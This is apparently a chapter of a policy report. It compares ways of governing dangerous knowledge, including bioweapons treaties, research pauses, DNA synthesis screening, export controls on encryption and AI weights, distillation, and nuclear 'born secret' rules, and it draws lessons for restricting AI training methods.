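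The technical objection was that visits would rarely catch a violator, since nearly every suspicious piece of equipment has a legitimate use. Iraq's case partly supports this, but also shows that inspectors can find evidence of a violation. UN teams with sweeping powers searched the country for four years after the Gulf War. They found that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, than its hospitals could use. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the following month, it also admitted that it had put them into weapons. No country that hadn't just lost a war would have accepted such inspections, and the draft protocol didn't ask for them.

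According to Daley, the political disputes were over commercial confidentiality, biodefense and export controls. Drug companies feared losing trade secrets. American officials did not want visitors to learn which agents the country could not defend against. In September 2001, the *New York Times* reported that US agencies had secretly built a small germ plant from commercial parts to find out whether terrorists could do the same. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen export restrictions on biotechnology, but the exporting countries refused.

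These causes reinforced each other. Because visits offered only modest confidence, opponents could argue that the visits were not worth the secrets they would expose. But the technical problem does not fully explain the outcome. Many other governments knew the same facts and were prepared to accept the draft, and most of the world had recently joined a chemical weapons treaty with similar uncertainties. Governments made a political choice about how much doubt to accept, as they had in the test-ban talks of 1963.

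### The talks in 2026

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed in 2022 to put verification back on the agenda, after 21 years of deadlock. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, follows the group that has been negotiating since then. The group works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text of the group's draft report. Iran and Russia have been the main objectors, though the United States has also questioned the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification.

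*Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, identifies transfer controls as another subject that remains deeply contested. Some members want easier access to biotechnology for peaceful use, while others insist on their right to refuse exports. The same dispute helped defeat the protocol in 2001.

The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. If it succeeds completely, the convention will get a mechanism for scientific advice, another for international cooperation, and a further working group to discuss verification, but no inspectors. The chair has warned that any process that isn't ready for next year's review conference may have to wait for the one in 2032.

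CBW Events also points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many feared in the 1970s, and gives the convention much of the credit. The convention probably deserves some, since it made the weapons illegitimate and no government now admits to having them. It is hard to know how much, because armies also have practical reasons to avoid a weapon that acts slowly and may infect their own side.

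### Pauses in research

The convention permits peaceful research, but some of it could start an epidemic through an accident or show someone else how to make a weapon. Scientists and funders have tried several times to restrict such research.

| | Whom it bound | How anyone knew who complied | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA pause, 1974** | Nobody formally; eleven leading scientists asked their colleagues worldwide | Reputation within a small field | About seven months | The Asilomar conference replaced it with safety rules |
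| **H5N1 influenza pause, 2012** | The 39 researchers who signed | A public pledge, in a field with few suitable laboratories | A year, instead of the planned 60 days | The signatories declared its aims met |
| **US funding pause, 2014** | Scientists using federal money for certain work on three viruses | Grant applications and progress reports | Three years and two months | A new federal review process |
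| **US rules since May 2025** | Scientists and institutions using federal life sciences money | Written statements and, under the 2026 policy, audits | Still in force | |
| **Call to avoid mirror life, 2024** | Nobody, except through funders that adopt it | Publications and grants | Still in force | |

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in July 1974 asking other scientists to postpone a few kinds of experiment, such as inserting genes from tumor viruses into bacteria. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume, with riskier experiments confined to more secure laboratories. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. The rules were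 voluntary for companies, and most followed them.

That pause is the usual example of scientists governing themselves, and it worked. It was also easy to obey, because few laboratories could do the experiments, the leaders of the field had asked for it, and everyone expected to resume work within a year or so. The Soviet government founded Biopreparat in the same year as Berg's letter, partly to apply the new genetics to weapons.

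The 2012 pause followed experiments in Rotterdam and Wisconsin that made a strain of H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. A US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details of the methods. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers agreed to stop such experiments while governments considered what to do. The board then reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind. Both papers appeared in full, methods included, by the end of June, while the pause on new experiments was still in effect.

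In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and other agents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Such research is often called gain-of-function research. The pause halted 21 projects, ten of which NIH later allowed to continue. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

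Funders relied on scientists to report their own work, both during the pause and afterward. In 2021 NIH said that the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, which passed NIH money to a laboratory in Wuhan, had not promptly reported that mice infected with an altered bat coronavirus became sicker than expected. The experiment was already over by then. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result promptly.

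### The funding ban since 2025

A stricter US review policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that set it aside, told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a replacement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In September, the American magazine Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky work on viruses.

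The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than ten months late. It bars federal funding for experiments that aim at any of seven outcomes, or run a substantial risk of one, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, defeating a vaccine and recreating an extinct pathogen. Scientists must state in writing whether their project might involve such experiments, and their institution must certify the application. A single federal body reviews doubtful cases and may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

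No earlier restraint on research had checks like these. The policy also replaces a list of pathogens with a definition based on outcomes, which avoids the problem chemical inspectors had with unlisted Novichoks. But scientists now have to predict what an experiment will do and how a reviewer will weigh the harm.

虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, as fearing that the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research could be too loose or too strict. It also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 have not resumed, and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, a slow-spreading and treatable disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the ban would make it harder to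 respond to future outbreaks.

The policy is the government's toughest restriction on biology research, but whether it binds an institution depends on federal funding. A university that takes federal life sciences funds must also report any privately funded research of this kind. A company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to take equivalent precautions. According to a footnote, stopping such work nationwide would require a new law. Purely computational research is also mostly exempt, even when its purpose is to design new biological agents.

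### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right glove. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that bacteria built entirely from the opposite forms might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They thought nobody could build one for at least a decade. The scientists, some of whom had worked toward mirror life themselves, asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

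The 2026 US policy bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but 虎嗅网 reports that no government has prohibited the research by law and that scientists disagree about whether a ban now would be premature. Deciding where research should stop is part of the difficulty, because the methods for making individual mirror-image molecules are also steps toward making a whole mirror cell. These molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

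This is still probably the most promising attempt to keep a dangerous idea from becoming a capability. The scientists objected before anyone had succeeded, few laboratories could make progress, and no industry depends on the final step. The US funding ban and the H5N1 pause, by contrast, came after the experiments had shown what was possible.

### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists who want a stretch of DNA usually order it from a company that makes it from a typed sequence. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus this way, without a natural sample. A skilled team could now recreate the virus from its published sequence, which gave these companies a new responsibility. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups developed screening software for the companies in the following years, well before any government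 required it.

When a customer orders DNA from a synthesis company, software compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and an expert reviews any match. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. If it is not satisfied, it refuses the order and may tell the police. Screening does not make the design harder to copy, but turning the design into a physical molecule requires help from a supplier that can refuse.

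The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen orders, has long estimated that they hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Many smaller suppliers are not members. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set goals for 2030 of having more than 80% of companies screen both orders and customers, and 90% recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These goals suggest that practice today falls short. The screening software itself looks fairly good. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) found recently upgraded tools effective against AI-altered sequences, but saw an urgent need for other approaches as AI improves.

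On November 5, 2026, the White House made screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory for part of the American market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the rules. Anyone spending federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must use approved screening software, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will approve the software and test it with mock attacks. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory, must block any job that an approved screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

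The policy does not cover private buyers. A supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening, so it avoids a cost that competitors that do screen must bear. Many of those competitors therefore want a law requiring screening. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress for one, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill in January, the U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), and the House has its own version. Neither bill had passed by mid-November.

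王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that American experts also worry that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time without assured funding, and that the policy applies only in the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about the policy's limited reach, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American rules. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have efforts of their own.

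### What would carry over to AI research

A ban based on purpose, like those on biological and chemical weapons, would be easy to extend to dangerous capabilities that depend on ideas. It would make a covert project illegal whatever method it used, and give insiders a clear reason to report it. But the Soviet Biopreparat program shows how long a determined government can ignore such a ban when nobody can check compliance.

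Conditions on funding would work poorly for AI. They work in biology because universities do much of the research and depend on government grants, so five years without federal money could close a laboratory. The leading AI developers get their money from investment and sales. A government could threaten their public contracts, but that would have little effect on a company with a billion private users, and none on a small group that bought its own chips. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars, which a wealthy individual could afford.

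Journals have even less influence over AI research. An editor can delay a biology paper, as happened with the H5N1 work, because biologists need reputable publications for jobs and grants. AI researchers routinely post papers online before any editor sees them, and companies either keep their best methods secret or announce them on their own websites. Funders and journals could still affect university research, which matters because many of the training innovations that Barnett examined needed only a few chips. But if universities stopped, companies could continue the work.

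A more fundamental difference is that proposed bans on AI research have to restrict ordinary, profitable work, while the biology pauses mostly did not. Biologists can avoid building a mirror bacterium and still do nearly everything else they care about. But every AI developer wants cheaper training, and a method that makes a harmless model cheaper to train may do the same for a dangerous one.

DNA screening is the best of these precedents for governing AI, as long as the user still needs a supplier. Companies that rent out chips could check their customers in much the same way, although this would not cover a group that owned its hardware. Screening also protects directly against pathogens designed with AI, however little compute the model took to train, because someone still has to make the pathogen and a DNA supplier can refuse the order without knowing that the model exists. This protection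 covers only biological attacks, since computer viruses do not have to be manufactured.

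## Export controls on technical knowledge

A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order because the customer needs what it makes. Export controls apply a similar idea to knowledge by letting a government require people with valuable know-how to ask permission before sharing it abroad. Officials use the term "intangible technology transfer" for the spread of controlled know-how by email, teaching, conversation or download.

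Much of the litigation over such controls has taken place in the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the American rules for dual-use items, and the State Department administers stricter ones for arms.

### Following one email

Suppose an engineer in California wants to email an unpublished design for an advanced AI chip to a company in Shanghai. Under BIS's *Part 734*, the regulation that sets the scope of the dual-use rules, and the Commerce Control List, which catalogs sensitive items, she has to answer five questions:

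1. Is the design "technology"? The rules use this word for information needed to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. A chip layout qualifies, but a sales forecast doesn't.
2. Does an exemption apply? The rules leave out published information, the contents of patents and the material of regular university courses. They also leave out the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions. The engineer's employer keeps the design secret, so she has no exemption.
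3. Is the design on the list? The list includes AI chips above a certain performance and the technology for making them. Most unlisted technology can go to most countries without a license.
4. Who will receive it, where, and for what? A design may need a license for China but not for Canada. If the recipient is a blacklisted company or a weapons program, even unlisted technology may need one.
5. Does a license exception cover the transfer? If not, she has to apply to the bureau, which can approve the transfer, attach conditions or refuse.

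Customs officers never see the email, so the system depends on the engineer asking these questions herself. Willful violators face up to 20 years in prison. Small changes in what she does can change the answer:

| What the engineer does with the design | Does she need a license? |
|---|---|
| Describes it by phone to someone in Shanghai | Yes, because speech can transfer technology too |
| Shows it to a Chinese colleague in California who has a work visa | Yes |
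| Shows it to a Chinese colleague who is a permanent US resident | No |
| Stores it in Brazil with end-to-end encryption | No, unless she gives a foreigner the means to decrypt it |
| Sends it to a journal's foreign reviewers, with her employer's consent, for open publication | No |
| Posts it on a public website, with her employer's consent | No, because it is then published |

Under the dual-use rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, such as a colleague with a work visa, is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities, high-technology laboratories and biochemical firms among the organizations that typically need licenses for such exports. The arms rules count every citizenship a person has ever held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. An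 engineer who left Iran and became a Canadian citizen is therefore Canadian under the dual-use rules, but both Canadian and Iranian under the arms rules.

In 2008, a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of violating arms export controls, and he went to prison on a four-year sentence. He had let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work on an Air Force project to control drones with plasma, and had taken some of the data to China. Universities usually rely on the fundamental research exemption for laboratory work, but it did not cover Roth's project because the contract restricted who could see the results.

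That exemption reflects President Reagan's 1985 directive that federal agencies leave fundamental research unrestricted and classify whatever was too dangerous to publish.

### Encryption as a munition

For most of the Cold War, American law put encryption in the same category as tanks and missiles. This caused little trouble while its main users were soldiers, spies and diplomats. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. The next year an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, warned a professional society that publishing such work without a license might break the arms export rules. Researchers presented their papers anyway. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that requiring private scientists to get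 a license before disclosing cryptographic ideas violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The government continued to control encryption software, mainly by limiting the length of the key. A key is a number, and an eavesdropper who can't find a flaw in the encryption method has to try every possible key. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about a trillion. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, so Netscape offered a 128-bit web browser to Americans and a 40-bit one to everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version in eight days with the computers he had at hand. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley student, broke another 40-bit key in under four hours.

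Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free program for strong encryption called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had exported a munition without a license, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

U.S. export controls have treated printed source code more leniently than the same code in electronic form. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer named Phil Karn export a cryptography textbook, but told him he would need a license to export a disk containing the book's source code. In 1997 PGP's developers used this distinction to send a new version to Europe as a set of books, which volunteers scanned and turned back into a working program. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still exempts printed books of encryption source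 code but treats electronic versions separately.

In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly but let the government obtain the key with legal authorization. Civil liberties groups and technology companies opposed the chip, and almost nobody bought devices that used it.

### What the courts decided

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms export license, and he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counts as speech. In December she ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. The government moved commercial encryption to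 the Commerce Department's dual-use rules at the end of that month, and the following year she found those rules unconstitutional too.

In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with Judge Patel by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licenses and that applicants had no prompt way to challenge a refusal in court. It limited its decision to encryption source code and declined to hold that all software is speech. Less than five months later, the court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, the rehearing never took place, and in 2003 she dismissed the case because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat of enforcement.

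Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. He lost in the lower court, but in April 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges also said that national security could justify regulating code because of what it does. They did not decide whether the export rules violated the First Amendment, and sent the case back for reconsideration under the newly relaxed rules.

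The rulings that survive from these cases do not establish that the US government can't restrict code, though people often cite them as proof of that. In 2001 a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order forbidding a website to post a program that unlocked DVDs. Officials who tried to stop someone from posting a dangerous training program would face a serious constitutional challenge, but they might win it.

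### What the encryption controls achieved

The government loosened the controls in stages. When it moved encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, it also let companies export 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to add a way for officials to recover the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that also supported Bernstein's lawsuit, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export retail encryption products of any strength to most customers after a single review, and let anyone post encryption source code publicly after notifying the government.

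U.S. export controls delayed strong encryption in ordinary products for most of a decade. Many people use whatever encryption their software comes with, and companies disliked maintaining separate domestic and export versions, so some Americans received weak encryption as well. But the controls did not keep strong encryption from foreigners who looked for it. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Two programmers in Australia had written SSLeay, which developed into OpenSSL, one of the most widely used encryption libraries.

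An intelligence agency could reasonably consider that a partial success, because it can learn a lot from people who don't bother to protect themselves. Controls on a dangerous AI capability are less likely to succeed, because the people most likely to cause a catastrophe with it are also likely to make an effort to get it, and it may take only one of them to cause one.

The weak versions also stayed in use after the rules that required them had ended. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers would still provide export-grade keys on request. In the attack they called FREAK, someone who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website could request a 512-bit export key, which some browsers wrongly accepted. (This was a different type of key from the 40-bit kind, and 512 bits was weak for it.) Breaking the key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. More than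 a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted were open to the attack, including the NSA's. Within the next year, researchers found two more attacks that exploited export-grade encryption.

### Intrusion software

The dispute over encryption was partly about privacy and commerce. A later control on hacking tools had a more sympathetic purpose but also ran into problems. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states now agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items, which each member puts into its own law. In December 2013, the members added controls related to "intrusion software" after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

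The definition of intrusion software covered software that evades detection or defeats a device's defenses, and then either takes or alters data or makes the device follow outside instructions. Members controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating this software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

Security researchers objected strongly when the US government published its draft version of the controls on intrusion software in 2015. To show that a flaw is real, a researcher often has to write a working attack and explain it to the software's maker, who may be in another country. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses. HP withdrew its support for a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because it found the rules too complicated to follow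 with confidence.

The United States shelved its draft rule and renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017, the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response, and narrowed the software entry to tools that command and control intrusion software. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

The effect of an export control also depends heavily on the officials who issue licenses. Italy adopted the Wassenaar control but gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad license to sell abroad. It revoked the license in 2016, after leaked emails exposed the company's dealings with repressive governments.

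The researchers were right about the original wording, because it described how the software worked, and defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. An entry for efficient AI training methods would have a worse version of this problem, because every developer wants those methods.

### China and TikTok's algorithm

China has had more success controlling a method that belonged to a single company. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell its American business. Two weeks later the Chinese government revised its list of restricted technology exports for the first time since 2008. One new entry covered technology for recommending content to individual users by analyzing their data. The entry did not name TikTok, but it plainly covered the algorithm that chooses which videos TikTok's users see, so any sale that included the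 algorithm now needed a Chinese license.

The export listing was one reason the 2020 sale never went through, and another was that American courts had blocked parts of Trump's action. A 2024 American law again required ByteDance to give up control. In September 2025 a Chinese official said that the two governments had agreed on a framework that included licensing the algorithm. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the joint venture that took over TikTok's American business in January 2026, and the venture committed to retraining the algorithm on American users' data.

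China's control gave its government a say in the terms, though it did not keep the algorithm out of the United States. The government had this leverage because ByteDance had never published the full system and could hardly have ignored a refusal, with its headquarters, much of its staff and a large business in China.

### The control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Bureau of Industry and Security added the weights of advanced AI models to its export control list. The entry covered models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more whose developers had not published the weights. Exporters would need a license for any country, with an exception for companies in the United States and 18 allies that met security conditions. For most other destinations, officials would refuse licenses by default. Customers abroad could still use the models over the internet.

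The bureau exempted published weights. It also exempted any unpublished model less capable than the best published one, since nobody would have a reason to steal it. Developers could do limited extra training on published weights without making the result subject to export controls.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) bases its controls on the argument that an adversary might copy a model's architecture and supporting code, but could not train its own weights without thousands of advanced chips. Controlling both the chips and the finished weights would therefore cover both ways of getting an advanced model. This argument was sensible at the time, but a low-compute training method would defeat it, because a group that knew the method could train its own model on sixteen chips without importing anyone's weights.

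The framework also cited unpublished algorithmic advances as one reason closed models outperformed open ones trained with similar compute. But the new entry covered only weights, so an engineer could have emailed one of those advances to a foreign colleague without a license unless another rule required one.

The control never took practical effect. Companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The bureau did not formally remove the entry for weights until November 19, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By then the threshold would have missed some of the most advanced models. According to Kaplan's disclosure in December 2026, some of the Claude models that advanced the state of the art that year took less than 10^26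 FLOP to train.

### Distillation

A foreign developer can also use distillation to learn from an American model without obtaining its weights. Distillation requires only the model's answers, which a paying customer can get over the internet. The January 2025 rule deliberately left this access open.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Defense One, 2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed, so each account might look innocent on its own.

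The US government's response to distillation attacks has been mostly preparatory. On April 22, 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would require the government to assess the attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorize sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day, the White House science office issued a memo telling agencies to share intelligence with developers and help them strengthen their defenses. The memo is a policy statement and carries no sanctions, according to The Next Web. IAPS, a think tank, urges the government in *AI Distillation Attacks* to add ways to hold offenders accountable and to consider their access to advanced chips. By October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on its main export blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

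The companies have done more themselves. Zhou describes how Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which had helped people extract the model's reasoning. These defenses may be working. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed a planned November release of its next flagship model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites an unnamed source who attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. One anonymous source is thin evidence, and the article also mentions chip restrictions as a possible cause of further delay.

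Z.AI released a smaller model that month, with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match the performance of models with two to three trillion. Parameter counts don't translate directly into training compute, but developers who can't get enough chips or distilled data have a strong reason to look for such savings. Controls that slow Chinese developers now may therefore encourage research that makes chips matter less.

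Distillation is also difficult to prohibit outright. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) notes that it is legal and common elsewhere. Developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. A company that sells access can choose its customers, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but it cannot control answers that someone has already collected or a model whose weights anyone can download.

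### Remote access to chips

The newest American rule returns to controlling hardware. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in data centers in other countries, which gave them computing power without importing the chips. BIS (2026) says the rule, in force since November 19, 2026, is meant to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around the limits on shipping chips.

An exporter now needs a license to supply covered chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies when someone later changes how the chips are used. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Linked data centers are counted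 together toward this threshold.

An H100 rates about 15,800 on this scale, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 760 of them. The sixteen-chip cluster described earlier uses only 2% of this allowance. At the 40% efficiency assumed for that cluster, 760 H100s would deliver about 10^25 FLOP in a year, about a tenth of the rough estimate of 10^26 for a model near the top of the 2026 range. But if the requirement falls sixfold a year, it will reach 10^25 in about fifteen months.

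The rule still matters for large developers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. Chips evidently still constrain a company trying to keep up with the best American models. The rule would have little effect on a group that wanted only to reproduce a particular capability after it had become cheap.

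### Licensing a method that few people know

If a company found a way to train a dangerous model on sixteen chips and kept the method secret, the government would have a reasonable chance of controlling the method's export. It would need to notify only a few holders, who would already have commercial reasons to guard the method. Investigators could treat any transfer abroad as a definite violation and trace it to someone who had access. Once the method is public, anyone can pass it on, and the exemption for published information makes that legal.

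BIS could also act quickly, using a temporary category for items that are not yet on the regular list while it decides on a permanent classification. In January 2020 it used this category to control software that trains neural networks to recognize objects in satellite and aerial images. To control a training method the same way, the government would first have to learn about the method. It would then have to describe it precisely enough for companies to know what they couldn't send, while revealing as little as possible to everyone else.

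The owner could legally end the control by publishing the knowledge. Congress or the bureau could try to close that gap, and the current rules contain two partial precedents. Some encryption software remains under control after publication unless its source code meets extra conditions. Files that a computer-controlled machine can use to make a gun or its frame also remain under control after publication. Both exceptions concern working software or machine-ready files, so a matching rule for AI might cover complete training code but not a paper explaining the idea, from which a competent engineer could write the code.

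Secrecy would not stop competitors from finding a method of their own, as DeepSeek did within four months of OpenAI's first reasoning model. A license requirement might keep emails, consulting work and deemed exports from shortening such a lead, but it would do little to lengthen it.

Export controls also have a domestic gap. An American employee who leaves with the method and shares it with other Americans in the United States has not exported anything. The employer could sue for theft of trade secrets, but the export rules would not stop the group from training the model in the United States.

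## Government and company secrecy

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, controls nuclear knowledge inside the United States as well as at its borders. An American who tells other Americans at home a secret way to make a nuclear weapon could go to prison. Export rules do not prohibit Americans from sharing a secret AI training method with each other at home.

### Information that is secret from birth

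The US Atomic Energy Act creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material for them, and on using that material to generate energy. Such data is restricted from the start, even if no one in the government has seen it, and stays restricted until officials remove it from the category. If a retired physicist with no security clearance thinks of a better way to enrich uranium and writes it down at home, her notes are, on a literal reading of the act, immediately Restricted Data. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Anyone who discloses it with reason to believe that this will harm the United States or help another country faces up to ten years in prison, or up to life if they intended either result.

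Under ordinary classification, by contrast, information is open unless an authorized official decides that releasing it would damage national security, and the official normally sets a date when the secrecy ends. Officials can use this system only on information that the government owns, produces or controls (Secrecy News, *DOE CLASSIFIES PRIVATELY HELD INFO*, 2001), so they couldn't use it on the physicist's notes.

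The born-secret rule was easier to defend in 1946, when nearly everyone who knew how to build a bomb had worked for a government. Acton calls the American policy of the next eight years "develop and deny", because the United States developed nuclear technology and refused to transfer any of it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. The 1954 act then let private companies see some Restricted Data so they could build civilian reactors.

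### The hydrogen bomb article

In the late 1970s Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training and no security clearance, set out to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that secrecy mostly kept citizens out of the debate over nuclear weapons. He read encyclopedias and published reports, toured weapons factories and asked scientists questions. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article and sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that about a fifth of it was Restricted Data and offered to rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and in March 1979 the government sued.

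Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction that month forbidding the magazine to publish the restricted parts. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building the weapon would still take a great deal of money, material and industrial capacity. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop the weapon faster, and that wrongly allowing publication could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

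The magazine appealed, and while the case was pending the secret came out in other ways. A researcher working with the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, where officials had put it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a California programmer who collected documents about nuclear weapons, worked out his own account of the design and sent it in a letter to a senator. On September 16 a newspaper in Madison printed the letter. The government dropped the case as moot the next day, and Morland's article appeared in the magazine's November issue.

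The appeals court therefore never decided whether the First Amendment lets the government restrict information that a private citizen put together from public sources. *Article VIII*, the research section of a draft AI treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the Supreme Court also lost its chance to rule on the born-secret doctrine. A government that tried to extend the doctrine to AI would rely on a power no higher court has tested.

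The lawsuit also helped reveal the secret it was meant to protect. Morland had made an informed guess, with some errors, and any foreign weapons laboratory could infer from the government's reaction that much of it was right. Governments worried that adding Novichoks to the chemical weapons schedules would give away information in the same way. Still, there is no public evidence that the article helped anyone build a hydrogen bomb, which needs an atomic bomb to set it off.

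### Secret patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows potentially sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. According to PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms*, an order lasts a year and the government can renew it annually. Inventors can claim compensation for the loss, but those who disobey can lose that claim and the right to a patent, and can go to prison for up to two years.

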